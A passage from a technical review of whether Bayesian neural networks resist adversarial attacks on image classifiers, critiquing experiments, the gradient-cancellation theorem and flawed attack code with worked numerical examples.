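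Their comparisons also narrow down what has to be carried through the layers. Moment matching, an older technique that computes the mean and variance after each activation and treats the result as a Gaussian, gave no gain under PGD when they combined it with a different loss. That version also discards covariances. In a test on a small network with four ReLU layers, the propagated distribution overlapped the true one by 98% with covariances and by about 25% without them. Later Bayesian work has often dropped covariances to save computation. *Variational Density Propagation Continual Learning* (2023) passes on only the variances, and *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) assumes that activations are independent. Robustness results from the full version should not be assumed to hold for these simpler methods without new tests.

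Here too, robustness to noise and robustness to attacks required different training settings. When Petersen and colleagues trained without covariances, their networks resisted PGD attacks only if the assumed input noise was rather large, and resisted Gaussian noise only if the assumed noise was rather small.

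## Sampled-weight Bayesian networks compared with standard CNNs

Moment propagation needs only one pass through the network, but most BNNs draw several sets of weights and average the results. Researchers have reported gains in robustness for these sampled networks too. The largest, 76 percentage points, is wider than any gap the Rowan group found on MNIST or CIFAR-10. However, if the researchers computed the attack on the CNN and then showed the same images to the Bayesian network, they tested only whether the two networks make the same mistakes, not whether the Bayesian network resists attacks computed on it.

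### Traffic signs and satellite images

Pang and colleagues ran the broadest of these comparisons. They built two kinds of Bayesian model from VGG-16, a widely used CNN with 16 layers of weights. The first kind has a distribution over the weights in every layer, while the second has a Bayesian classifier at the end but keeps fixed weights in the convolutional layers that extract the features. They trained these models with BBB and several closely related forms of variational inference, then tested them on photographs of German traffic signs in 43 classes and on small satellite images with and without aircraft.

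The table gives the percentage accuracy on traffic signs, averaged over five runs. Where there are several training methods, it shows the lowest and highest results. The attacks have a radius of 0.10.

| Disturbance | CNN | Every layer Bayesian | Only the classifier Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3 | 97.2–97.3 | 95.4–96.9 |
| Gaussian | 96.2 | 97.2–97.3 | 95.3–96.9 |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 76.9 | 80.8–84.1 | 73.3–79.4 |
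| Speckle noise | 15.2 | 26.9–34.1 | 10.1–17.5 |
| FGSM | 28.8 | 58.9–60.0 | 53.4–57.1 |
| PGD | 2.4 | 77.9–78.8 | 73.1–76.8 |
| MIM (PGD-like, with momentum) | 2.3 | 61.6–62.9 | 54.0–58.9 |
| Square (random search) | 15.3 | 80.2–85.7 | 67.9–76.5 |

The Gaussian row gives almost no information about robustness. No model's accuracy changed by more than 0.1 points, and some rose slightly, so the disturbance must have been very mild. Pang and colleagues do not state its level, and they call it blur in one place and "noisy blur" in another, so it may not be pixel noise.

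The models did differ under speckle noise, which scales with the brightness of each pixel. The fully Bayesian networks kept 27% to 34% accuracy and the CNN 15%, a difference well beyond the variation between runs. But the Bayesian networks had no such advantage on the satellite images, where every model scored between 73% and 75% under speckle. The team concluded that Bayesian networks have limited benefits against disturbances of this kind.

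The attacks produced much larger gaps in accuracy. Under PGD the CNN was almost always wrong, while the Bayesian models classified about three quarters of the signs correctly. At a radius of 0.15 their accuracy was 67% to 73%. Pang and colleagues computed all the adversarial images on the CNN, so each attack row compares a white-box attack on the CNN with a transfer attack on the Bayesian models.

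### What a transferred attack can show

Two networks can be equally fragile and still differ greatly in such a test. The linear classifier used earlier to compare noise with attacks has 784 weights of size 0.01 and classifies an image correctly by a score of 1. A second classifier could have weights of the same size and the same score on this image, but with signs that match the first one's at only 70% of the pixels.

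FGSM computed on the first classifier, with a radius of 0.3, lowers that classifier's score by 2.35 and changes the class. On the second classifier, 70% of the pixel changes lower the score and 30% raise it. The drop is

$$(0.7-0.3)\times 2.35 = 0.94,$$

so the image stays on the correct side. An attack computed on the second classifier would defeat it at a radius of 0.13, exactly as for the first. Neither classifier is Bayesian, yet a results table would show one collapsing and the other holding.

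The experiment lacks a control in which a second CNN, trained from a different random start, is tested on the same adversarial images. If that CNN also kept 70% or more, the Bayesian treatment would have added little. Pang and colleagues report no such test, though they repeated their procedure five times and may already have had the extra CNNs. Attacking the Bayesian models and testing the CNN on the resulting images would have been just as informative.

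The results suggest that much of the gap comes from transferring attacks computed on the CNN to the Bayesian models. PGD did far more damage than FGSM to the CNN, but less damage than FGSM to every Bayesian model on the traffic signs. A multi-step attack like PGD fits its changes closely to one network, so it loses some of its effect on another. If the team had computed both attacks on the Bayesian models, PGD should have been the stronger one.

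The results for models with a Bayesian classifier and fixed convolutional layers support the same conclusion. Under speckle and salt-and-pepper noise, which are the same for every model, these networks did about as well as the CNN or worse. On PGD images made for the CNN, they scored more than 70 points higher. Pang and colleagues welcomed this result because it would mean that a Bayesian classifier, which takes little computation, is enough for robustness. But any separately trained network would have some of the same advantage on these images. The noise results can't settle whether the Bayesian classifier itself helps against attacks, because a network's resistance to noise often differs from its resistance to attacks.

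On the satellite images, attacks computed on the CNN also misled the Bayesian networks most of the time. Under PGD at 0.10, the Bayesian networks kept only 21% to 28% accuracy, compared with 1.8% for the CNN and about 50% for guessing between the two classes. An attack on a two-class problem can push an image toward only one wrong class, which probably makes different networks more likely to fail together.

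The FGSM results are also flawed. The CNN kept about 28% accuracy on traffic signs under both FGSM and BIM (essentially PGD without the random start), and both figures fell by at most half a point when the radius grew from 0.10 to 0.15. PGD reduced the same network's accuracy to 2.4%. Most likely, the CNN's gradient was zero for more than a quarter of the images, so FGSM and BIM left them unchanged. The reported distances fit this explanation, because FGSM moves pixels by the full radius whenever it has a gradient, yet the largest change per image averaged only 0.071. If so, about 29% of the FGSM images shown to the Bayesian models were clean. The models' accuracy on the rest would have been roughly 36% to 45%, instead of the 53% to 60% measured on all images.

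The experiment measures protection against an attacker who has a standard CNN but no access to the Bayesian network in use. This is realistic, since many systems start from public models, but the result depends on the attacker's effort. *Efficient and Transferable Adversarial Examples from Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020) used sampled Bayesian networks to generate attacks on ordinary CNNs. On CIFAR-10, the share of images that fooled the target levelled off only after about six training cycles, each of which supplied several sampled networks. A Bayesian network would therefore probably face stronger attackers than the one in the tests by Pang and colleagues, who had only a single CNN.

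The Square attack could have given a better test with little extra effort. It uses random search instead of gradients, so it can attack a Bayesian network directly without any risk of gradient masking. Pang and colleagues ran it on the CNN and transferred the resulting adversarial examples to the Bayesian networks, as they did with the other attacks. They leave attacks designed for Bayesian networks to future work, along with the question of whether their gains come from Bayesian statistics or from averaging several networks.

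### Attacks computed on the Bayesian network

A sampled network uses new weights on each pass, so a white-box attack that computes a gradient from one pass relies on weights that may never be sampled again. *Adversarial Examples Detection with Bayesian Neural Network* (2021) treats ordinary PGD as too weak against a BNN for this reason and estimates each gradient from several passes. A study that uses ordinary PGD can therefore underestimate a BNN's vulnerability even when it attacks the BNN directly.

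An early white-box comparison came from Li and Gal (2017), in *Dropout Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks with Alpha-divergences*. They used MNIST and a fully connected network with three hidden layers of 1,000 units, so their result concerns a simpler design than a CNN. They trained one deterministic version and three with dropout, and averaged ten passes for each dropout prediction. The dropout versions differ in a number $\alpha$ in the training loss, which for one image, leaving out the weight penalty, is

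$$-\frac{1}{\alpha}\log\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}p(y\mid x,w_k)^{\alpha}.$$

With $\alpha=1$, this is the usual cross-entropy of the averaged prediction. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, it becomes the average of the separate networks' losses, as in standard variational inference.

Li and Gal attacked these networks with FGSM at radii from 0 to 0.5. They also ran a targeted attack that pushed images of all other digits towards "0" in steps of 0.01, for up to about 40 steps. The dropout networks kept higher accuracy under both attacks, and the one with $\alpha=1$ did best under FGSM. Li and Gal plot the accuracies without listing them, and they do not specify how many dropout samples they used to compute each gradient. If they used only one, part of the advantage may come from the randomness of the attack.

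Their comparison also mixes the effect of training with that of averaging. The deterministic network had plain maximum-likelihood training, while the others trained with dropout and a penalty on large weights and also used averaging at test time. Switching dropout off at test time in those networks would have separated the two effects. Results at the upper end of the FGSM range are also hard to interpret, because at a perturbation size of 0.5 an attacker can erase the image entirely, so any accuracy above chance reflects a weak attack.

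Wang, Ren and colleagues (2019), in *Function Space Particle Optimization for Bayesian Neural Networks*, removed one of these doubts. Their method trains a fixed set of networks, called particles, that together stand for the posterior. It resembles an ensemble, except that an extra force keeps the members from making identical predictions. If $f^i$ and $f^j$ are the outputs of two particles on the same images, the force on particle $i$ is proportional to

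$$\sum_{j} k(f^i,f^j)\,(f^i-f^j),$$

where $k$ is large when the two outputs are similar. Particles that agree closely push each other apart, and particles that already disagree hardly interact. Without this force, many different weight settings could end up computing nearly the same function, and averaging them would gain little.

On MNIST, Wang and colleagues used the same network design and targeted attack as Li and Gal. They computed the gradient on the averaged prediction. Because the 20 particles are fixed, the attacker has access to the exact networks that will make the prediction. Their method was more robust than Monte Carlo dropout and an older particle method, but they did not include a deterministic network on this task.

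The CIFAR-10 test is more useful here because it uses ResNet-32, a residual CNN, and has two deterministic baselines: a single network and an ensemble of eight, the same number as the particles. Clean accuracies were close, at 92.5% for the single network, 93.7% for the ensemble and 93.4% for the particles. Under white-box FGSM, the particles did better than both baselines. Since the ensemble also averages eight networks, its lower accuracy under attack suggests that the enforced disagreement between particles helped. But FGSM takes only one step, and if the particles' gradients point in different directions, a single step along their average may fail where PGD would succeed. As in the earlier study, the results appear as curves, so the exact size of the gain is hard to determine.

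Uchendu, Campoy and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to White-Box Adversarial Attacks*, used stronger attacks on several Bayesian architectures, including a version of DenseNet (a CNN in which each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers in its block). They tested these networks on CIFAR-10 and photographs of aircraft, using FGSM, PGD, and versions of both with expectation over transformation (EOT). EOT addresses the problem of changing weights by averaging the gradient over many random draws.

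They report that at least one BNN beat the traditional networks in every experiment. This claim is weaker than it sounds. If three Bayesian models and one standard network were equally robust and differed only by chance, at least one of the three would come out ahead three times in four. Winning every experiment makes luck a less likely explanation, but only to the extent that the experiments are independent, and tests that reuse the same trained models are not. The result would be more convincing if one Bayesian model, chosen beforehand, had won each time.

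*Adv-BNN* (2018) had already reached the opposite result on the same CIFAR-10 images. It adjusted PGD for the random weights and found that using a Bayesian network without adversarial training did not improve robustness. Feng and colleagues later re-examined the claim for several inference methods.

### Counting the sampled networks that fail

A different way to take account of the randomness is to ask how many of the sampled networks an attack can fool. Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks*, define the probability of failure for an image $x^*$ as

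$$p = P_{w}\big(\text{some } x \in T \text{ receives a different class from } x^*\big),$$

where $T$ is the set of changed images that the attacker may use and $w$ is drawn from the posterior. To estimate it, they draw one network, attack it, record whether the class changed, and repeat. The number of draws $n$ needed for an error below $\theta$, except with probability $\gamma$, is

$$n > \frac{1}{2\theta^2}\log\frac{2}{\gamma}.$$

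With both set to 0.075, this gives 292 draws, and a tighter bound brings the number below 200 when nearly all the networks fail the check or nearly all pass. The guarantee covers only the error from sampling weights. When the check is an attack such as PGD, an adversarial example may exist even if the attack doesn't find one.

Cardelli and colleagues compared HMC, variational inference with BBB, and Monte Carlo dropout. They tested a fully connected network with 512 hidden units on 50 MNIST test images, and a small CNN with about 4.3 million weights on two classes of traffic signs. They ran FGSM and PGD at a range of strengths, computing a separate attack for each sampled network. The networks sampled with dropout tended to all withstand an attack or all fail, so dropout behaved almost like a deterministic model. It withstood weak attacks on MNIST, but HMC was more robust to strong ones.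 HMC was also the most robust on the traffic signs, though it was sometimes less accurate than the other two methods.

These differences don't show that HMC beats a standard CNN, because the study has no deterministic baseline. The HMC network also reached only about 87% accuracy on clean MNIST images, compared with 98% for the dropout and particle networks of Wang and colleagues. Cardelli and colleagues used five small steps per sample, so their samples may have been far from the true posterior. Their measure compares each prediction with the network's own answer on the original image, even if that answer was wrong, so a network that called every image a "1" would score as perfectly robust.

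The probability $p$ also cannot be converted into the robust accuracy of the averaged prediction. If each of ten sampled networks has a different weakness, separate attacks may fool all ten even though no single image fools their average. The averaged prediction can also be wrong when most of the networks are right. For example, if six networks give the correct class in a two-class task a probability of 0.55 on the same attacked image and the other four give it 0.05, the average is only 0.35.

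### The reported gains by type of attack

The gains in the table are relative to a standard network wherever the study included one.

| Study | Networks and images | Attack | Computed on | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues | VGG-16, traffic signs | PGD, radius 0.10 | The CNN (transfer) | 71 to 76 points |
| Pang and colleagues | VGG-16, satellite images | PGD, radius 0.10 | The CNN (transfer) | 19 to 27 points |
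| Li and Gal | Fully connected, MNIST | FGSM up to 0.5; targeted steps of 0.01 | Each tested network (white-box) | Higher accuracy curves for dropout |
| Wang and colleagues | Fully connected, MNIST | Targeted steps of 0.01 | The averaged prediction (white-box) | Ahead of dropout; no standard network |
| Wang and colleagues | ResNet-32, CIFAR-10 | FGSM | Each tested model (white-box) | Ahead of a single CNN and an ensemble |
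| Uchendu and colleagues | DenseNet and others, CIFAR-10 and aircraft | FGSM and PGD, with and without EOT | Each tested model (white-box) | At least one BNN ahead in every experiment |
| Cardelli and colleagues | Fully connected, MNIST; small CNN, traffic signs | FGSM and PGD | Each sampled network (white-box) | HMC ahead under strong attacks; no standard network |

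## The theoretical argument that averaging cancels an attacker's gradients

Several of the white-box comparisons found Bayesian networks more robust than standard ones without explaining why. Carbone, Wicker and colleagues (2020) offered a mathematical explanation in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks*. They argued that when an attacker averages the loss gradients of many sampled networks, the gradients cancel exactly in a certain limit, even if the attacker could easily fool each network on its own. The same six researchers revised and extended the proof in *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues, 2022).

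### The steps of the argument

An MNIST image has 784 pixels, but handwritten digits vary in far fewer ways, such as slant, thickness and the size of a loop. Nearly all other combinations of pixel values look like static. The argument therefore assumes that real images lie on a smooth surface (a manifold) with far fewer dimensions than pixel space. From any image, a few directions run along the surface and most lead off it. Starting from a 7, for example, moving along the surface could produce a more slanted 7, while moving off it could produce a 7 overlaid with a faint pattern that no pen would make.

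Next, suppose that a very wide network has trained on unlimited data and reached zero loss everywhere on the surface. Moving along the surface leaves the loss at zero, so the gradient has no component in that direction. Any remaining gradient points off the surface, so an attack that follows it moves the input off the surface.

The training images contain no information about how the output should change off the surface. For any network that fits them, Carbone and colleagues construct another that gives the same output at every point of the surface but has the opposite off-surface gradient at the image under attack. They do this by adding a small bump to the network's function. The bump is zero on the surface and reverses the slope at that image, and a wide enough network can represent the sum. Both networks explain the data equally well, so under an uninformative prior (one that favours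 neither) they have the same posterior weight, and their gradients cancel. For almost every $x$ on the surface, this gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{w\sim p(w\mid\mathcal{D})}\big[\nabla_x L(x,w)\big] = 0.$$

The theorem requires a fully trained network in the infinite-width limit, unlimited data, a surface that is smooth almost everywhere, an uninformative prior and the exact posterior.

Data on a line in the plane show the mechanism. Let each image have two pixels of equal brightness, so that all the data lie on the line $x_1 = x_2$, and let a positive score mean the correct class. Every function of the form

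$$f_c(x) = \tfrac12(x_1+x_2) + c\,(x_1-x_2)$$

gives the same scores on the line, so the data cannot determine $c$. At the image (1, 1) the score is 1. If $c = 5$, the gradient is (5.5, −4.5), and FGSM brings the score down to zero with a radius of only 0.1. If $c = -5$, the gradient is (−4.5, 5.5), and the same radius is enough, but the attack has to move both pixels the other way. The average of the two functions has the gradient (0.5, 0.5), and an attacker needs a radius of 1 to defeat it.

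The 2020 proof has a gap at the pairing step. It shows that each network has an opposite, but the gradients cancel only if networks and their opposites are equally common in the posterior. Bortolussi and colleagues point out this requirement themselves, and they describe the earlier claim about the average as a conjecture.

### The proof for a flat surface

Their 2022 paper closes the gap for data on a flat surface through the origin (a linear subspace), such as the line above. It uses the fact that an infinitely wide BNN with independent Gaussian priors behaves like a Gaussian process, whose kernel $K(x,x')$ is the covariance between the outputs at two inputs. After training, the average output is a weighted sum over the training images:

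$$m(x) = \sum_i a_i\,K(x,x_i),$$

where the coefficients $a_i$ do not depend on $x$. Suppose that the kernel depends on the dot product of its inputs, $K(x,x') = g(x\cdot x')$, and let $v$ be a direction perpendicular to the surface. The slope of the average output in that direction is

$$\sum_i a_i\,g'(x\cdot x_i)\,(v\cdot x_i) = 0,$$

because $v\cdot x_i = 0$ for every training image. The kernel of a fully connected network also depends on the length of $x$, but this only adds terms containing $v\cdot x$, which is zero too. The result holds for any number of training images and extends to classification. It concerns the average only, and the off-surface gradients of the sampled networks still vary.

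To test this, Bortolussi and colleagues trained small networks on a regression task with data on the line $x_1 = x_2$. With 512 hidden units, the average gradient pointing off the line was 0.013 to 0.048 for HMC, depending on the assumed label noise, and 0.123 for a deterministic network. With 16 units, it was 0.056 to 0.113 for HMC and 0.434 for the deterministic network. Gradients along the line were similar for all the networks, at 1.2 to 1.6.

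A symmetry argument gives the same result at any width. Reflecting every input through the surface leaves the training images unchanged, along with any prior that puts equal, independent Gaussians on the first-layer weights. Each network therefore has an equally probable mirror image with the opposite off-surface gradient.

However, deterministic networks can have the same property when the surface is flat. Ordinary gradient descent changes the first-layer weights only along the directions in which the training images lie, so the off-surface weights keep their random starting values. If those values are Gaussian, they cancel across a deep ensemble just as they do across a posterior. Weight decay shrinks the off-surface weights to zero, because the network's outputs on the training images don't depend on them. The output of even a single deterministic network then doesn't change when an image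 moves off the surface. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer a BNN to a well-regularised deterministic network in the flat case, which is the only one with a complete proof.

### From the limit to 60,000 images

Real images don't lie on a flat surface. In MNIST, some border pixels are black in every training image, and the proof applies to those pixels. The 60,000 images span almost all the other directions, so hardly any other $v$ is perpendicular to all of them. Bortolussi and colleagues expect the cancellation to hold approximately on curved surfaces, because with many kernels only nearby training images affect a prediction. Wide ReLU networks don't fit this description well. For one wide ReLU layer without biases, the kernel between two images of equal norm whose non-black pixels don't overlap is about a third ($1/\pi$) of the kernel between an image and itself.

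Bortolussi and colleagues state that the result extends to CNNs, but this is also doubtful because a CNN's kernels may weight pixels differently. With weights $c_j$, the last step of the proof requires $\sum_j c_j v_j x_j = 0$, which does not follow from $\sum_j v_j x_j = 0$. In the two-pixel example, $v = (1,-1)$ is perpendicular to $x = (1,1)$, but with weights of 2 and 1 the weighted sum is 1.

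If the loss is exactly zero, averaging isn't needed to remove the gradient. Cross-entropy and squared error cannot be negative, so a point of zero loss is a minimum in every direction, and the gradient there is zero for each network separately, Bayesian or not. Averaging can matter only when the loss is small but not zero, or when the argument concerns the slope of the output, as the 2022 proof does. In practice the loss is well above zero. The HMC networks whose gradients the two papers measured reached about 95% accuracy on MNIST and 89% on FashionMNIST, so some gradient along the surface must remain as well.

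The exact posterior also can't be computed in practice. The HMC runs used 10 to 20 integration steps per sample, a tiny fraction of the number Izmailov and colleagues used on a larger network. With BBB, if the mean weights produce a slope off the surface at some image, most of the sampled networks will share it, so averaging will not remove it.

Even with an exact posterior, averaging a finite number of sampled networks does not cancel the gradients completely. Suppose each network has a gradient of magnitude 0.1 at every one of 784 pixels, with independent random signs. FGSM at radius 0.1 then moves the score of one network by 7.8. The same attack on the average of 50 networks moves the score by about 0.9, and on the average of 250 by about 0.4. The protection would be considerable, but an attacker who knows which samples the model will use can exploit the remaining gradient.

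### A zero gradient and a step of size ε

The theorem describes the slope at a single point, and an attacker is free to move away from that point. In the line example, suppose that half the sampled networks have the score $1 + 2t - 8t^2$ at distance $t$ from the line, and the other half $1 - 2t - 8t^2$. The average is

$$1 - 8t^2.$$

The average score has zero slope at $t = 0$, yet at $t = 0.4$ it is −0.28 and the model errs. Ruling this out would require a limit on how fast the slope can change, which the theorem does not provide. The distances are also large, since an attack of radius 0.1 on all 784 pixels moves an MNIST image by a Euclidean distance of 2.8.

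Standard attacks do not stay at the data point either. PGD's random starting point almost certainly lies off the surface, where the theorem does not apply. FGSM uses only the gradient's sign, so even a tiny remaining gradient produces a full-size step. Carbone and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and both papers limit the theoretical guarantee to gradient-based attacks. Because of gradient masking, a proof that the gradient vanishes does not show that no adversarial examples exist.

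### The experiments on MNIST and FashionMNIST

Both papers measured how the average loss gradient changes as the number of posterior samples increases. It shrank for both HMC and variational inference with BBB, but faster for HMC. In the 2020 paper, it levelled off near zero at about 100 samples.

They then attacked the networks with FGSM and with 15 steps of PGD. Carbone and colleagues computed each gradient from 250 posterior samples, used 500 test images and a radius of 0.1, and added a control that randomly moves each pixel up or down by the full radius. Bortolussi and colleagues used 50 samples and reduced the radius on FashionMNIST to 0.05. The table gives accuracy in percent.

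| Images and method | 2020, random signs | 2020, FGSM | 2020, PGD | 2022, clean | 2022, FGSM | 2022, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, deterministic | – | – | – | 98.4 | 37.6 | 33.4 |
| MNIST, VI | 95.6 | 93.6 | 93.8 | 97.4 | 62.3 | 50.8 |
| MNIST, HMC | 85.0 | 96.0 | 97.0 | 91.4 | 87.6 | 86.4 |
| FashionMNIST, deterministic | – | – | – | 89.1 | 51.0 | 41.0 |
| FashionMNIST, VI | 74.4 | 83.4 | 91.6 | 86.2 | 62.2 | 58.1 |
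| FashionMNIST, HMC | 81.2 | 84.8 | 82.6 | 82.8 | 66.1 | 63.9 |

In three of the four rows from 2020, random signs did more damage than PGD. Carbone and colleagues take this as confirmation that vanishing gradients make the attacks ineffective. It also shows that the PGD figures understate the worst-case damage. On MNIST, the HMC network misclassified 15% of images under random signs but only 3% under PGD. The random changes were within the attacker's radius, so the network's true robust accuracy is at most 85%. An attack that does less damage than random changes is a standard symptom of gradient masking.

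The 2022 accuracies under attack are mostly much lower. Under PGD on MNIST, the VI network was 51% accurate, compared with 94% in 2020 at the same radius. On FashionMNIST, both Bayesian networks did worse than in 2020, although the radius was half as large. The networks and the number of samples differ between the papers, so it's hard to say which change mattered most.

The MNIST result for HMC is still the strongest in the 2022 paper. The HMC network's accuracy fell by five points, compared with 65 for the deterministic network. But its accuracy on clean images was 91.4%, roughly that of a linear classifier and seven points below the deterministic network. The HMC network is the most robust of the three MNIST models and also the furthest from the zero loss that the original argument assumes. Feng and colleagues later failed to reproduce the MNIST results, partly because the average of the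 networks' gradients is not the gradient of their averaged prediction.

A comparison with deep ensembles in the supplement to the 2020 paper fits the theory poorly. Under PGD on MNIST, an ensemble of 100 deterministic networks kept 0.3% accuracy, a single deterministic network 1.5% and a VI network 89.8%. Carbone and colleagues conclude that averaging over different starting weights is not enough for robustness. But deep ensembles came closer to HMC than standard VI did in tests by Izmailov and colleagues. If closeness to the posterior caused the robustness, the ensemble should have done at least as well as VI. Something else about the VI network, or about the attack on it, probably explains the difference.

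The team also trained more than 1,000 networks with different settings. Among the HMC networks, FGSM changed the class probabilities of the more accurate ones less, but the trend was the opposite for the deterministic networks and, to a lesser degree, the VI networks. The plots cannot be used to rank the three methods, because the team chose a different attack strength for each.

In 2022 it added ZOO, an attack that estimates the gradient from small changes in the model's output. HMC again did best and the deterministic networks worst. ZOO doesn't need the network's own gradients, but it still follows the local slope, so it could also fail against a model whose output is flat near the image and wrong further away.

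### Idealised networks and synthetic spheres

Gal and Smith (2018), in *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*, had earlier sought a guarantee that doesn't depend on gradients. Their first condition is that no transformation that preserves the true class, such as a small shift of a digit, changes the network's output. The second is that epistemic uncertainty rises above a threshold everywhere outside small neighbourhoods of the training images and their transformed copies. The output is continuous and stays close to the correct answer inside these neighbourhoods, and the network is too uncertain to make a confident prediction elsewhere. They define an adversarial example as a confident error, so a network that meets both conditions has none.

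The second condition already contains most of the conclusion. Gal and Smith also state that they have not proved that any network meets the theorem's conditions. The theorem permits errors made with low confidence, which count against robust accuracy, so a network could satisfy it and still lose much of its accuracy under attack.

They approximated the ideal with HMC on 5,000 synthetic images of the digits 0, 1 and 4. A momentum-based attack at radius 0.2 changed the label in 32% of cases for the resulting Bayesian network and 97% for a deterministic one. But random noise of the same magnitude changed it in 23% of cases for the Bayesian network and only 3% for the deterministic one. The attack was weak because it sampled only one network to compute each gradient.

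The argument of Carbone and colleagues concerns attacks that leave the data surface, but an attacker can also stay on it. In *Bayesian Adversarial Spheres* (Bekasov and Murray, 2018), the two classes are concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, and the attacker may move only along a sphere. The model is logistic regression on the squared coordinates, not a deep network, so it is feasible to sample the posterior accurately. With 1,000 training points, the version with a single set of weights made almost no errors on 100,000 validation points, but the attack found points on the spheres where this model assigned a probability of 0.999 to the wrong class. Limited data had left errors on the data surface, which their argument rules out by assuming zero loss.

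Sampling the posterior lowered that probability to 0.558, so the prediction was still wrong but no longer confident. When Bekasov and Murray drew a fresh set of 1,000 samples, the probability for the same points fell to 0.205, so the attack had partly exploited the original samples. A bootstrap ensemble, which trains each member on a random resample of the data, stayed at 0.96 in both tests. The attack never left the data surface, so the ensemble's failure here cannot be due to a lack of variation off that surface, the explanation Carbone and colleagues give.

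### The effect of the prior

Where the data leave the weights undetermined, the prior controls how strongly the sampled networks respond to off-surface changes. A wide prior allows steep slopes, which then have to cancel when the networks are averaged. A narrow prior keeps each network's slope small and could limit the change in output over the attacker's whole radius.

Blaas and Roberts (2021), in *The Effect of Prior Lipschitz Continuity on the Adversarial Robustness*, tested this with BBB. They varied the prior variance and estimated the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of a change in output to the change in input that causes it. They trained networks with three small hidden layers on 5,000 images and attacked them with three variants of PGD at radius 0.1. The table gives their MNIST results, averaged over five runs.

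| Prior variance | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz constant after training | 0.0 | 3.7 | 7.6 | 32.6 |
| Loss under attack | 2.3 | 3.6 | 6.6 | 18.5 |
| Clean accuracy (%) | 10.0 | 94.5 | 94.8 | 93.3 |
| Accuracy under attack (%) | 10.0 | 23.6 | 30.9 | 20.5 |

A narrower prior lowered the Lipschitz constant and the loss under attack, as expected. Accuracy under attack peaked at a prior variance of 1, and at 0.01 the network predicted the same class for every image. Blaas and Roberts suggest that a narrow prior may also shrink the margin between the top two classes, so that a smaller change reverses them. On FashionMNIST no setting kept more than 9% accuracy. The VI networks of Carbone and colleagues, with the same kind of inference and the same radius, kept 94% and 92% under PGD. Blaas and Roberts's networks were much smaller and were trained on a twelfth of the data,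 but the gap is wide enough to show that variational inference does not reliably give the protection that the theory describes.

More structured priors may do better than a single variance for all weights. Arnstad, Rønneberg and Storvik (2026), in *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks*, give each hidden unit a fixed budget of variance and divide it unevenly among the incoming weights:

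$$w_{jk} \sim \mathcal{N}\big(0,\ \tau^2\lambda_j^2\,\xi_{jk}\big), \qquad \sum_k \xi_{jk} = 1.$$

Here $\tau$ sets the overall scale, $\lambda_j$ the budget of unit $j$, and $\xi_{jk}$ the share of that budget given to input $k$. Most shares are close to zero, so the network learns to ignore many inputs, and an attacker gains little by changing those. Arnstad and colleagues report robustness under adversarial attack for networks with one hidden layer of 16 units, sampled with HMC. Their experiments use tabular data, where some columns are often irrelevant. In one simulated task, only five of the ten inputs affect the answer. In photographs, nearly every pixel carries some information about the class, so a prior that discards inputs would probably help less.

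## Re-tests that attack the averaged prediction

The theorem about cancelling gradients applies to an idealised network, so the practical case for Bayesian robustness depends on experiments. In those of Carbone and colleagues, for example, BNNs kept more than 90% accuracy on MNIST under PGD. Feng and colleagues examined the code behind these experiments and found errors that had weakened the attacks. When they corrected the errors and attacked at the usual MNIST radius, accuracy fell almost to zero. They also trained BNNs with four kinds of inference and found no significant difference in robust accuracy between BNNs and deterministic networks. Their criticism concerns *inherent* robustness, which would come from the Bayesian treatment alone, without training on attacked images.

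### The slope of the average

A BNN chooses the class with the largest averaged probability, so an attacker has to lower the averaged probability of the correct class. The code of Carbone and colleagues took a slightly different approach, averaging the loss gradients of the individual sampled networks.

Suppose that two sampled networks give the correct class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3. As one pixel gets brighter, the probabilities change at rates of +0.09 and −0.03. The slopes of the log-probabilities are $0.09/0.9 = 0.1$ and $-0.03/0.3 = -0.1$. Their average is zero, so an attacker who averages the gradients sees no reason to change the pixel. But the averaged probability is 0.6 and its slope is 0.03, so the slope of its logarithm is

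$$\frac{0.03}{0.6} = 0.05.$$

Darkening the pixel lowers the averaged prediction, and an attacker who uses the right gradient will do so.

In general, if network $m$ gives the correct class probability $p_m$ and $\bar p$ is the average, then

$$\nabla_x \log \bar p = \sum_m \frac{p_m}{\sum_k p_k}\,\nabla_x \log p_m.$$

Each network's weight is proportional to the probability it still gives the correct class, so the weights in the example are 0.75 and 0.25. The plain average weights all networks equally, including those the attack has already fooled. Pushing one network's probability from 0.01 to 0.001 raises its own loss by 2.3 but lowers the two networks' average probability by only 0.0045. An attacker who follows the plain average can therefore waste much of the radius on networks that are already fooled.

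Däubener and Fischer (2022) point out in *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks* that the average of the loss gradients equals the gradient of the averaged prediction's loss when the loss is linear in the network's outputs. Cross-entropy is convex rather than linear, and Feng and colleagues call the averaged gradient the weaker attack for convex losses. The difference also limits what the 2020 theorem could establish, because the loss gradients can average to zero while the averaged prediction still has a nonzero gradient. Papers use the name EOT for both procedures, so the name alone does not show which one a study used.

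### A second softmax, and gradients rounded to zero

Standard attack software takes logits as input and applies softmax as part of the loss, which suits a deterministic network. A BNN has to apply softmax to each sampled network's output before averaging, so its averaged output already consists of probabilities. If the tester passes these probabilities to the standard loss, the software applies softmax a second time.

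With ten classes, a perfect prediction gives the correct class a probability of 1 and the other nine 0. A second softmax turns the 1 into

$$\frac{e^1}{e^1+9e^0} \approx 0.23.$$

If a prediction puts all its probability on one wrong class, the second softmax still gives the correct class 0.085. The loss therefore varies only between 1.46 and 2.46, whereas the real cross-entropy ranges from zero to infinity. FGSM and PGD use only the gradient's sign, so a flatter loss does not in itself shorten their steps, but it can change their direction because it weights the ten classes differently. Feng and colleagues found the double softmax in all the code they examined, which came from three separate lines of work.

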